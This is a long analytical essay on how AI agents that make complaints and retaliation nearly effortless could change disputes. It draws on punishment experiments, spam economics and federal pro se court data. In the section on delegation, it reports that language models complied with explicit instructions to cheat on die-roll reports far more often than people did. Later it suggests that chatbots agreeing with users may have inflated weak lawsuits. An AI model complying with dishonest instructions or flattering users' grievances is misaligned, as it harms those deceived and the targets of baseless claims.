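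Much of the damage came from people not daring to punish, and editors who expect retaliation may hold back too. A field experiment by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, found the same fear of retaliation among members of the public. People were no more likely to confront someone over a serious violation than over a minor one, and they worried more about counter-punishment when the violation was serious. They might be less afraid if an agent complained for them anonymously, whether the complaint was just or petty.

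In Nikiforakis's experiment, players could retaliate only once per round. *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds* (Nikiforakis and Engelmann, 2011) tested whether quarrels would escalate by letting the players' actions determine how many rounds of punishment followed. The players recognized the danger of a feud and used strategies that prevented one. People seem fairly good at avoiding feuds when they can see one coming and have to choose each act of retaliation themselves. An AI agent with a standing instruction to answer every attack would remove that choice, and two such agents could retaliate against each other many times before either user checked.

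Punishment tends to raise earnings more in longer games, because cooperation rises and people need to punish less. Engelmann and Nikiforakis therefore ran a game of 30 rounds, and found that punishment raised earnings only when the target could not avenge it. In a 20-round game where early decisions affected later ones, Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) found that groups that punished heavily at the start often provoked retaliation and did badly over the long run, while groups that punished cautiously did better.

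Conversation helped more. Andrighetto and colleagues (2016) let players who kept the same identifiers throughout the game message one another. Contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could also take revenge. It is unclear how well this result applies to quarrels in which an AI agent writes the messages, since a message that took no effort is weaker evidence of its sender's intentions.

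### When people punish those who contribute

Herrmann and colleagues tested the usual assumption in the experiments above, that free riders are the natural target of punishment, by running the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston and Melbourne, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than they had. In Muscat and Athens, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had about as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call the punishment of these contributors antisocial punishment.

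When participants could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions almost without exception (a rank correlation of −0.90). Compared with the same game without punishment, the chance to punish increased contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier studies had consistently found increases, but they had mostly recruited students in the United States and western Europe.

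Revenge seems to explain some antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but those who had received more punishment in one round dealt out more antisocial punishment in the next. They could reasonably suspect high contributors, who were the most likely to punish free riding. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) gave players many successive opportunities to punish and found no antisocial punishment at the first. They concluded that in the usual game, which has only one opportunity, most antisocial punishment is retaliation in advance against people who seem likely to punish.

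Such guesswork could become common if agents let people attack anonymously. A target who receives five anonymous complaints in a month will probably suspect whoever has criticized them openly, and may use their own agent to retaliate against that person. Open critics would then face retaliation for other people's attacks, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in those where more people excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A comparison of sixteen groups of students is not enough to establish causation. But it is doubtful that private retaliation can make up for weak courts, since people who cooperate seem to be punished more harshly where courts are weak.

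The experiments suggest that cheap punishment raises cooperation when it costs the target much more than the punisher, falls on free riders, and can't be answered by retaliation. It also raises earnings, but only if the group stays together long enough to recover the money lost to punishment. AI agents reduce the effort of punishing, but they do nothing to ensure these other conditions. They probably make retaliation easier, because the target can have an agent too.

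The price of punishment can also be negative, so that the punisher earns money. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, a 2025 experiment with 950 people, one player received $20 and either kept it or split it evenly with another. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had chosen, and in some versions received a bonus for doing so. Paying the punisher undermined cooperation, plausibly because people see little point in behaving well if they expect to lose the money anyway. The nearest equivalent among AI agents would be a campaign that earns its operator money, for instance through settlements or online attention.

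### Delay and the fading of resentment

In all these games, people decide within minutes of the offence, whereas a campaign that takes weeks of spare time gives anger a chance to subside. Researchers can measure part of that effect with a different game, the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so turning down a small offer means paying to hurt someone who has been unfair.

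In *Let Me Sleep on It*, Grimm and Mengel (2011) made some players wait about ten minutes between seeing the offer and answering it. Fewer than 20% of those who answered at once accepted a low offer, compared with 60 to 80% of those who had waited, although revenge cost both groups the same. Finding the right complaint form can take far longer than ten minutes. If the result holds more widely, the delay involved in laborious revenge could restrain people as much as the effort does.

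The evidence is mixed, however. *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game* (Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg, 2001) found no such drop in rejections when players waited an hour. People sometimes use a pause to rehearse a grievance, so what they do during the wait may matter more than its length.

In *On the Form and Function of Forgiving* (2010), the psychologist Michael McCullough, Luna and colleagues studied real offences. They repeatedly asked people who had recently been hurt how much they wanted revenge or wanted to avoid the offender. People typically forgave quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Much of the desire for revenge therefore fades early, while a person working alone would still be starting a campaign against the offender. People differ widely, though, and a few hold a grievance for decades.

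Brooding seems to keep resentment going. McCullough, Bono and Root (2007), in *Rumination, Emotion, and Forgiveness*, followed people over time and found that when they dwelt on the offence more than they usually did, they became less forgiving, apparently because dwelling on it made them angrier. Holding a grudge in this sense takes regular mental work, and people who stop brooding tend to lose the grudge.

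An agent could carry on after its user had stopped caring, and could also revive the feeling by reporting back. A message that the charity regulator has acknowledged a complaint would remind the member of the history society of an insult they might otherwise have forgotten. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows fairly directly from what McCullough and colleagues found.

An agent designed with the same findings in mind could instead help by waiting a day before sending anything hostile, then asking whether the user still wanted to send it. This would restore some of the delay that the agent had removed. Results from the ultimatum game conflict, so it is hard to say how many users would change their minds.

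### Letting a machine do it

Handing an act to a machine may also change how people feel about the act. The best evidence comes from experiments on cheating. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing the examples it would learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

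About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who used a dial to instruct a machine, only 12 to 16% asked for full honesty. People who had to write an explicit rule for the machine were much more honest than those with the dial, because they could make it lie only by writing the lie into the rule. People with the dial could ask for profit without specifying how the machine should get it.

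In further experiments, people gave instructions in ordinary language to a human or to a language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from the model than from the human. But when told to cheat outright, the models complied far more often than people did. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current agents.

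Someone with a grudge can give vague instructions in the same way. "Make sure people know what this editor is like" is easier to type than a list of false or cruel sentences, and it leaves the agent to decide how far to go. It is uncertain whether people would exploit this vagueness for revenge as they do for money. People who lie about a die roll usually want to avoid feeling like liars, but someone taking revenge may want to feel responsible for it.

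In *Emergence and Collapse of Reciprocity in Semiautomatic Driving Coordination Experiments with Humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied a situation closer to a quarrel. They paired 300 people online to steer small robotic cars towards each other in a game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to give way but both lose if neither does. Over repeated rounds, unassisted pairs often learned to take turns.

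In an experiment by Shirado and colleagues, automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. Drivers with automatic steering, which swerved for them when a crash was near, stopped taking turns and pursued their own advantage, and kept doing so after the researchers switched the system off. Letting drivers talk to each other did not help, because those with automatic steering rarely did. The researchers suggest that braking supported the drivers' own decisions while steering replaced them. If a similar difference applies in disputes, an agent that stops its user from sending a rash message could preserve give and take, while one that conducts the whole exchange could erode it.

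Neither experiment measures the effect of saving people work. Reporting a die roll takes seconds, and instructing a machine to report it takes at least as long. The drivers played through the same game with or without assistance. The experiments instead changed how much of the decision people made themselves and their moral distance, the separation a person feels from an act that something else carries out. An agent used for retaliation would increase that distance and also save fifty hours, so its full effect could be larger than either line of research suggests.

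### What the laboratory price leaves out

Money is an imperfect substitute for effort. A player pays for punishment once, when most irritated, whereas someone facing fifty hours of work has many chances to give up, and busy people find the hours hardest to spare. A fee of 30 cents therefore probably understates how strongly tedious work discourages people.

The experiments also remove most of what makes retaliation risky. According to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), people who punish others in real life spend time and energy, risk injury and revenge, and may lose relationships with the target or with onlookers. In an anonymous game among strangers, nobody has a friendship to lose or has to face the target afterward. Real disputes usually involve people who know something about each other, which can make them more careful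 or more bitter.

The stakes in the laboratory are small for the target as well, who loses a few tokens rather than a job. A player can see exactly how many points another player assigned, whereas the target of a real complaint often cannot tell whether it was malicious. Players in these games also cannot make false accusations, because everyone in the group sees the contributions on screen, so even antisocial punishment is based on accurate information.

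No published experiment appears to have given people an AI agent to retaliate with. Such an experiment could first subject participants to a minor but real unfairness, such as a careless rejection of something they had spent an hour writing. All of them could then complain about the person responsible, but only half would have an agent to write and send the complaint. Comparing the two halves would show how many more people complain when an agent does the work. If some of the participants with an agent had to wait a day before using it, the experiment could begin to separate the effect of the labour from that of the delay.

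## What spam showed when sending became nearly free

Email is the best-measured case of a communication cost falling to almost nothing. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) reports that a printed advertisement cost between 25 cents and a dollar to address, produce and deliver, while spam, or unsolicited bulk email, cost a little under $80 per million messages, less than a hundredth of a cent each. Spammers want money rather than revenge, so their behaviour is only a partial guide to personal quarrels, but it does show how far volume can rise when sending is nearly free, who bears the burden, and which defences work.

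### What a botnet earned

Kanich and colleagues measured how people responded to spam by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of computers hijacked with malicious software). Storm's central servers sent message templates and address lists through relay machines to other infected computers, which sent the spam. The researchers ran eight relays and altered the instructions passing through them, so that spam Storm was already sending linked to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They could then count how many people visited and how many tried to buy something. The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy.

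| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

The 28 customers would have spent $2,731.88, or $7.86 for every million messages sent. All but one were buying male-enhancement products. Spammers usually worked on commission. If the pharmacy kept half, the sender earned $3.93 per million messages, so the campaign was profitable for the sender only if sending a million cost less than that. At the market price of $80 per million, the mailing would have cost almost $28,000 and brought the sender less than $1,400.

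Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the campaign themselves, in which case their main expense was the wages of two or three good programmers. The researchers estimate that the whole botnet could have brought in about $3.5 million a year in pharmacy sales. These figures are rough because they rest on only 28 sales. Chance alone could put the true break-even point anywhere from about $2.60 to $5.70 per million emails, and the researchers warn against applying their rates to other campaigns.

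One customer per 12 million messages was apparently enough to keep the business going. When an extra message costs almost nothing, senders have little reason to choose recipients carefully or stop at one attempt. Storm sent its 348 million pharmacy messages to only 214 million addresses.

### What everyone else lost

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or around $60 per person. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Losses were therefore roughly $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio is probably higher, because this one compares American losses with worldwide revenue.

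Revenue also overstates what the business gained. Savage (2013), a co-author of the Storm study, puts the spam trade's profit at 16.3% of revenue. At that margin, $200 million in sales would yield about $33 million in profit. But some of the remaining revenue went to spammers, who received commissions of 25 to 60%.

In the threshold model, an act of retaliation harmed its target only about twice as much as it benefited the person behind it. Spam is far more wasteful because almost everyone who receives it has no use for it. A personal campaign reaches fewer uninterested people, but comparing gains with losses means something different there, because the member of the history society is partly aiming for the editor's loss, while a spammer would be happy to make the same money without annoying anyone.

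### Why some scammers sound absurd

Some frauds take much more work than sending a mass email. When someone answers an email about a Nigerian fortune, the scammer has to keep up a long conversation, which is mostly wasted work if the person never pays. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that this is why the emails are so far-fetched. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer spends time only on promising victims and avoids the many people who would answer a plausible email but become suspicious later.

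Herley models the scammer's choice as a classification problem. Let G be the net gain from a person who pays, C the cost of a conversation with one who doesn't, and d the share of the population who would pay. Approaching everyone is profitable only if d > C/(G + C). If 1% would pay, for example, G must be more than 99 times C. Otherwise the scammer has to estimate each person's chance of paying and approach only those for whom it exceeds C/(G + C).

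AI systems that can hold the conversation reduce C. Suppose 1,000 people out of 100,000 would pay, and a success is initially worth nine times the cost of a wasted conversation. Suppose also that the scammer ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. With G held fixed and the bell-shaped scores that Herley uses as an example, his formulas imply that the most profitable strategy changes as follows.

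| Cost of a wasted conversation | Lowest chance of payment worth pursuing | Conversations | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 1,600 | 340 |
| One tenth | 1.1% | 17,500 | 800 |
| One hundredth | 0.11% | 62,600 | 980 |

The first tenfold fall in cost more than doubles the number of victims, but it multiplies the number of conversations by 11. Most of the additional people never pay and only lose time. An absurd opening also becomes less useful, because it still scares off potential victims, while the conversations it prevents now cost very little. Under the model, scams therefore become more plausible as well as more numerous. The model leaves out the work of collecting the money. Herley points out that emptying bank accounts requires recruiting and managing "mules", people who move the stolen funds, and a chatbot does not remove that difficulty.

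The same reasoning applies to a person seeking someone to act on a grievance. Suppose a complaint takes three hours to prepare and a successful one is worth a net 30 hours to the sender. Complaining to every possible employer, regulator and reporter is worthwhile only if at least one in 11 would act. If an agent reduces the sender's work to a minute per complaint, about one in 1,800 is enough. The editor could then face complaints to bodies that have almost nothing to do with the newsletter, because the sender no longer needs to work out which are worth approaching.

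### Postage paid in computation

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed making email take effort to send again, before spam became a large industry. One of the two computer scientists had recently come back from a short vacation to 241 messages. They did not want to charge money, since a note between friends should not cost as much as a stamp. Instead, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second.

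In one of their puzzles, the sender must find a square root of x modulo a large prime p, which means a number y whose square leaves the same remainder as x when divided by p. Checking y takes one multiplication, but finding it takes roughly a thousand for a prime of the recommended size. The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer cannot solve it once and reuse the answer. Recipients could exempt friends and mailing lists. Approved bulk senders could pay a fee to have a trusted agent solve the puzzles using a secret shortcut.

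Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, uses a simpler puzzle. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, then runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of apparently random digits. The computer keeps changing the number until the output starts with enough zeros. Such schemes are called proof-of-work.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. They then calculated in two ways how much the puzzles would need to limit spammers.

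The first calculation assumed that spammers bought their own computers. A machine cost about $1 a day, including the purchase price, electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer would want to make another $1 a day in profit. Spammers were charging around 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged as much as 0.1 cents and might do so again. At the higher price, a machine would bring in $2 a day by sending 2,000 messages. To limit spammers to that number, the puzzle for each message had to take 43 seconds.

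The second calculation assumed that spammers stole computing power. With a million hijacked machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle had to take 346 seconds.

Both limits were above the average of 60, but many legitimate users send far more than average, often in short bursts. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. If the limits applied by the hour, the puzzles would obstruct 5% to 13% of legitimate users, depending on which calculation set the difficulty. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a universal scheme would not work unless the gap between ordinary users and spammers were many times larger.

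The later figures from Storm weaken the first calculation. If a spammer earns only $3.93 per million messages, a machine costing $1 a day has to send about 254,000 messages a day to break even. Requiring a puzzle of about a third of a second for each message would prevent that, and few legitimate users would notice the delay. But filters had helped keep Storm's sales low, so a campaign facing only puzzles might have earned more. The second calculation still holds, since a million stolen machines solving such puzzles could send 254 billion messages a day, about twice an estimate of the world's daily spam in 2008.

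Adam Back replied to Laurie and Clayton that Hashcash did not have to be compulsory. For the time being, he was using it to reduce false positives, the genuine messages that spam filters reject by mistake. A sender who included a solved puzzle would have a better chance of getting through, and nobody else would be worse off. Years later, in a mailing-list discussion titled *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton argued that proof-of-work cannot be used to tell good senders from bad ones.

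Computational postage would do even less against a personal campaign. Dwork and Naor deliberately kept the computation small for individual letters, and a vendetta consists largely of individual letters. Suppose an agent sends 40 damaging emails about the newsletter editor. Even with Laurie and Clayton's hardest puzzle, the computer would finish in less than four hours, for about 16 cents. Having to spend their own time used to discourage people, but a computer can solve the puzzles while the user sleeps.

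### Filters, reputations and banks

Email stayed usable mainly because filters discarded spam before anyone read it. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see where messages landed. About seven in every 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, fewer than two at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through about 131 in 100,000. One campaign is too little evidence to rank the providers, but all of them spared their users nearly all the work of dealing with its spam.

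Some defences filter mail by its sender rather than its content. Many mail servers check blacklists of internet addresses that have recently sent spam. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one such list at some point. Of those listed after the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, half were listed within an hour and a half. Most mail domains accepted a smaller share of a machine's messages after it was listed, although some did not seem to use blacklists.

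Spammers adapted to each defence. They responded to blacklists by sending through other people's computers, and to filters that matched familiar text by varying the wording of every message. They also sent more. Laurie and Clayton's figures imply about 47 billion spam messages a day in 2004, when spam made up an estimated 65% of all email. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion a day by 2008. Filters reduced the effort of receiving spam without making people send less of it, and companies had to keep paying for the defences. Rao and Reiley say the annual losses would have been much higher without that investment.

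Language models make it easier to vary the wording of spam, which should make filters that depend on repeated text less effective. They help less when the spammer's address has a bad reputation. An agent that writes one message from its user's ordinary email account avoids both problems, because the wording is new and the account has a normal history.

Another approach was to stop spammers from getting paid. Savage describes a project called Click Trajectories, which traced everything a spammer needs to make money from a message. The researchers bought pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software from advertised sites to find the points where outside pressure would do the most damage. Web hosting was a poor target because spammers could replace it quickly and cheaply. A new internet domain could cost less than a dollar.

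Banks were much harder to replace. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such business. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Pressure on those banks, or on the card networks that connect them to customers, could disrupt far more spam than taking down individual websites. The trade was also concentrated among senders. Savage reports that 10% of affiliates, the independent advertisers who sent customers to the shops, brought in about 80% of revenue.

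### Where a personal quarrel differs

A business has to make a profit, but a person with a grudge may be willing to lose money. If the member of the history society pays $20 for a month's use of an agent and sends 40 messages, each costs 50 cents. That is more than 100,000 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign could have afforded per message. A charge of a few cents per message would ruin a spammer but make no difference to this member. It might still discourage people who are only mildly annoyed, since players in Anderson and Putterman's experiment bought less punishment when its price rose by a few cents.

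An accusation also requires less of its readers than an advertisement does. Two other Storm campaigns tried to persuade people to run a harmful program, one by offering an electronic postcard. Across the two, about one in 229,000 targeted addresses led to someone running the researchers' harmless substitute, around 54 times the pharmacy's rate of attempted purchases. The campaigns differed in many ways, one of which was that the postcard was free. A damaging story about an editor requires even less, because it can do harm if a few people who know the editor believe it.

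Having a single target makes the campaign harder to detect. Blacklists work because a spamming machine contacts thousands of strangers and some of them report it. Forty messages from a real person's account look like ordinary correspondence. A regulator may receive a flood of complaints, but if each comes from a different person about a different dispute, no sender stands out. Spam defences are more promising when many accounts send similar abuse to one person, because the messages form a pattern that can be detected.

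Filters also work partly because people lose almost nothing by missing an advertisement for a pharmacy. A complaint may be true, and discarding it can leave someone unpaid or in danger. The recipient's choice follows the same formula as the scammer's in Herley's model. Suppose reading a baseless complaint wastes two hours, while acting on a genuine one saves people the equivalent of 200 hours. Reading every complaint is then worthwhile as long as at least about 1% are genuine. An agency could receive 50 baseless complaints for every genuine one and still do more good by reading them all than by discarding them all.

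Recipients may not be free to delete a message the way they delete spam. A court has to deal with each filing even if it suspects that a machine wrote it, and an employer may not be able to safely ignore an accusation of misconduct. Courts can charge fees or screen cases, and software can sort and summarize claims, but someone still has to judge them.

Looking for bottlenecks probably carries over from spam better than filtering does. Spammers needed banks to turn clicks into money. Someone who wants to harm an editor often needs an employer, a court, a regulator or a publication to turn an accusation into a lost job or a damaged reputation. There are fewer of these institutions than people with grudges, and they can demand evidence before they act. But an attacker can bypass them by publishing the accusation directly, and institutions that demand evidence can turn away honest complainants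 who have little. The companies that provide agents are another bottleneck, since a few of them supply millions of users and can refuse some kinds of work. But unlike a bank handling pharmacy payments, they often cannot tell from the request whether the grievance is real.

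## Court and complaint records since chatbots arrived

Courts can't discard filings like spam, and they keep records of them. Those records now cover about three years in which anybody could ask a chatbot to write a complaint, so they are the best large test so far of whether people start more disputes when the writing takes less work. They mostly concern chatbots rather than agents, so a person still had to submit what the machine wrote and deal with the response.

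### More people suing without a lawyer

The best data come from the American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, along with 46 million docket entries, which record everything the parties and the judge add to a case. They left out prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation, such as suits over recalled products, and counted how often someone appeared pro se, or without a lawyer.

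| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Pro se cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Nearly all the extra cases come from self-represented plaintiffs, who brought an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Lawyers did not file fewer cases, so there is no clear sign that chatbots have taken work from them. But Shah and Levy can't tell how many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have hired a lawyer and how many would have dropped the matter.

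A near-doubling is a large increase for a court, but it is far smaller than the 55-fold rise in acts of retaliation that the threshold model produced when the work fell from five hours to one. Chatbots made drafting easier but left much of the rest of a lawsuit unchanged. A federal plaintiff still has to pay $405 to file, unless the court waives the fee, work out whether a federal court can hear the case, and respond to the other side's motions.

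### A comparison with the courts' own past

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive because everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time. There were no similar courts whose users lacked it, so they could only compare each court with its own past. They argue that the pro se share had been stable for so long that a sharp break after 2022 is hard to explain without AI. But another nationwide change at about the same time could have produced the same break. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, although in their conclusion they call the increase "technology-driven", which is more than the comparison can support.

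AI should help most where the main work is writing the opening document, so the researchers sorted 86 case categories by how common self-representation was before AI. The 48 "simple" categories, where it was common, include civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. The 38 "complex" ones include patents, product liability and insurance. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for categories that cover 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones. After 2022, the pro se (self-represented) share rose steeply in the simple categories and barely changed in the complex ones.

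This is weaker evidence for AI than it looks. A low share changes only a little even when the number of cases behind it nearly doubles. Shah and Levy's docket figures allow a rough check, because dividing total entries by entries per case gives the number of pro se cases.

| Pro se cases in their first 180 days, per court and quarter | Entries per case | Total entries | Implied number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
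| Simple, before AI | 16.4 | 802 | 49 |
| Simple, spring 2025 | 24.3 | 2,234 | 92 |
| Complex, before AI | 19.0 | 227 | 12 |
| Complex, spring 2025 | 19.2 | 413 | 22 |

On these figures, the number of pro se cases grew by about 88% in the simple categories and 80% in the complex ones. A burst of immigration petitions in Vermont may account for part of the complex growth, but the surge still looks much less concentrated in simple cases than the pro se shares suggest. The clearest difference is in the amount of paper per case, which rose by almost half in simple cases and hardly at all in complex ones. Intellectual property is a better example of a field that chatbots barely affected, since *The New Pro Se* found almost no change in its pro se share.

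More direct evidence comes from the complaints themselves. Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because each year's sample was only 200, the share of all early 2026 complaints that Pangram would flag could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

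The sample includes complaints filed by lawyers and by people representing themselves. Few are from self-represented people, because the sample comes from an archive of court papers downloaded by users of a browser extension, most of whom are lawyers, journalists and researchers. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI, and Shah and Levy expect the true figure for all complaints to be higher. The test shows that a growing amount of AI text is reaching the courts, but it can't show that those lawsuits would not have happened without AI.

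### More paper, similar outcomes

By spring 2025, pro se cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. About 87% more cases reached each court, and each case produced 38% more entries, up from 16.9 to 23.3. Most of this growth came late, so the average increase over the whole period since the end of 2022 is 64%.

Cases where both sides have lawyers also became busier, with entries per case up 23%. The contest model predicts this pattern when both sides get the same writing tool, though its example involved a tenfold increase in pages, far more than the courts have seen. An entry can be a plaintiff's motion, a defendant's reply or a judge's order, so the count doesn't isolate the plaintiff's contribution.

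The courts have so far kept up, closing about the same share of pro se cases within 180 days as they did before the pandemic. Shah and Levy included only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, because only the quick ones among newer cases would have finished, making recent cases seem faster than they are. The records do not show whether judges are working longer hours or giving each document less attention. Courts cannot stop accepting filings, as the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily did with submissions in 2023 after they rose to five times the usual number.

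Outcomes haven't changed much either. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% since. Settlements went from roughly 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. The number of cases resolved each quarter rose from about 2,000 to more than 4,000, while settlements rose from 390 to over 900 and dismissals from 1,200 to over 2,500. About a quarter of the additional cases therefore settled and about two-thirds were dismissed, which is close to the old pattern.

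The labour of drafting seems to have kept out good and bad cases in similar proportions, as one might expect of a barrier that depends on spare time and writing skill. If it had mainly protected institutions from weak claims, the newcomers should have done clearly worse than the people who used to file anyway, and as far as these rough categories can show, they didn't. The cases that take longer than 180 days could still turn out differently.

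### Complaints that look written by AI

*The New Pro Se* focuses on complaints that show signs of AI drafting. Cohen-Sasson's *Artificial Access to Justice* (2026) has the same abstract and is the same study under another title, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The study finds that the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. This does not independently confirm Shah and Levy's findings, because both studies use the same federal case database and largely the same records.

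Its new evidence comes from the text of 12,842 pro se complaints in two large fields where the rise was steep, civil rights and a mixed group of claims under other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson linked most of the complaints to case outcomes. Each complaint was scored on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and words that chatbots overuse. Those that ranked high enough on the three together were flagged as AI. Because some human writers also score high, the study compares the flagged share with its level in the years before ChatGPT. The share rose by 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on the courts' standard forms.

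The flagged complaints look more professional and do worse. Among freely written complaints since ChatGPT:

| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| From a plaintiff not seen before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

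Plaintiffs win too few judgments for the study to show whether flagged complaints win more or less often. The higher dismissal rate is compatible with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy found, because flagged complaints make up only about a sixth of the finished cases in this comparison. A gap of 7.5 points therefore raises the overall dismissal rate by only slightly more than one point.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot may be better at supplying citations than at drawing those facts out of its user. People may also be filing weaker cases now that drafting is easy, or they may have come to believe a poor case was a good one because a chatbot tended to agree with them. The study cannot separate these explanations. Inexperience could also matter, since the flagged complaints come more often from newcomers.

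The large share of newcomers weakens the idea that serial litigants are behind the rise. However, a "first-time" filer is someone whose name had not appeared earlier in a sample of two kinds of case since 2018, and that person may have sued elsewhere. Shah and Levy's preliminary check of surnames similarly suggested that existing filers are suing more often, but that new people account for far more of the growth. Pre-filing orders, which make a named person ask permission before suing again, would not affect most of these plaintiffs. Still, a fifth of the flagged complaints came from names already in the sample, and a few prolific filers can take up a lot of a court's time.

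### Debt, politics and the detector

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy attribute to AI an increase that has other plausible causes. Filings by people without lawyers began to climb in 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT became a mass product. Household debt also grew over those years, reaching $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers fell behind on their loans. Lenders sue borrowers who fall behind, and people who can't pay their card bills generally can't afford a lawyer.

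The debt explanation doesn't fit well with who is filing. People sued by card companies are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still lead people to sue, for instance over a foreclosure. But *The New Pro Se* found that the share of self-represented cases with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the fee, dropped from 42% to 36%. The total grew so much that this still implies roughly 31% more fee-waiver cases. Poor plaintiffs are part of the growth, but other people account for more of it.

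Shah and Levy say the Great Recession did not disturb the pro se share, but Georgetown Law reads their data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. If a recession could raise the share that much without chatbots, the share was less stable before 2023 than Shah and Levy suggest. *The New Pro Se* estimates that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by only 0.08 points a year from 2008 to 2022 and by 3.0 points a year afterwards, but a nearly flat trend could include a temporary rise. Even on Georgetown Law's figures, though, the recent rise was faster, at more than five points in two years compared with four points in four years during the recession.

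Politics may explain part of the jump in 2025. By that October, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that polices lenders, had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's civil rights division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. When agencies stop suing for people, some of them will sue on their own, and civil rights is one of the fields where self-representation grew most. More than half of the extra cases, about 10,000 of 18,280, arrived in fiscal 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% by September 2024, before the change of administration.

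Georgetown Law also distrusts the detector. The published test of Pangram did not include legal documents, and researchers have found other detectors wrongly flagging non-native speakers of English. Paraphrasing can also hide AI text, and in one test it cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. But when Shah and Levy ran Pangram on 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, it flagged only one, which answers much of the worry about false alarms. If Pangram missed AI text, use is higher than they report. The reply also wrongly treats all 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers.

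Georgetown Law's last objection is that calling self-represented people a burden blames them for using the only help they can afford, while companies use AI to file debt suits in bulk. The objection to blaming them is fair, but their filings still require a response. Justified lawsuits also take up judges' time, often more than hopeless ones do. Whether the extra work is worth doing depends on how many of the claims are good.

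### Letters to British public bodies

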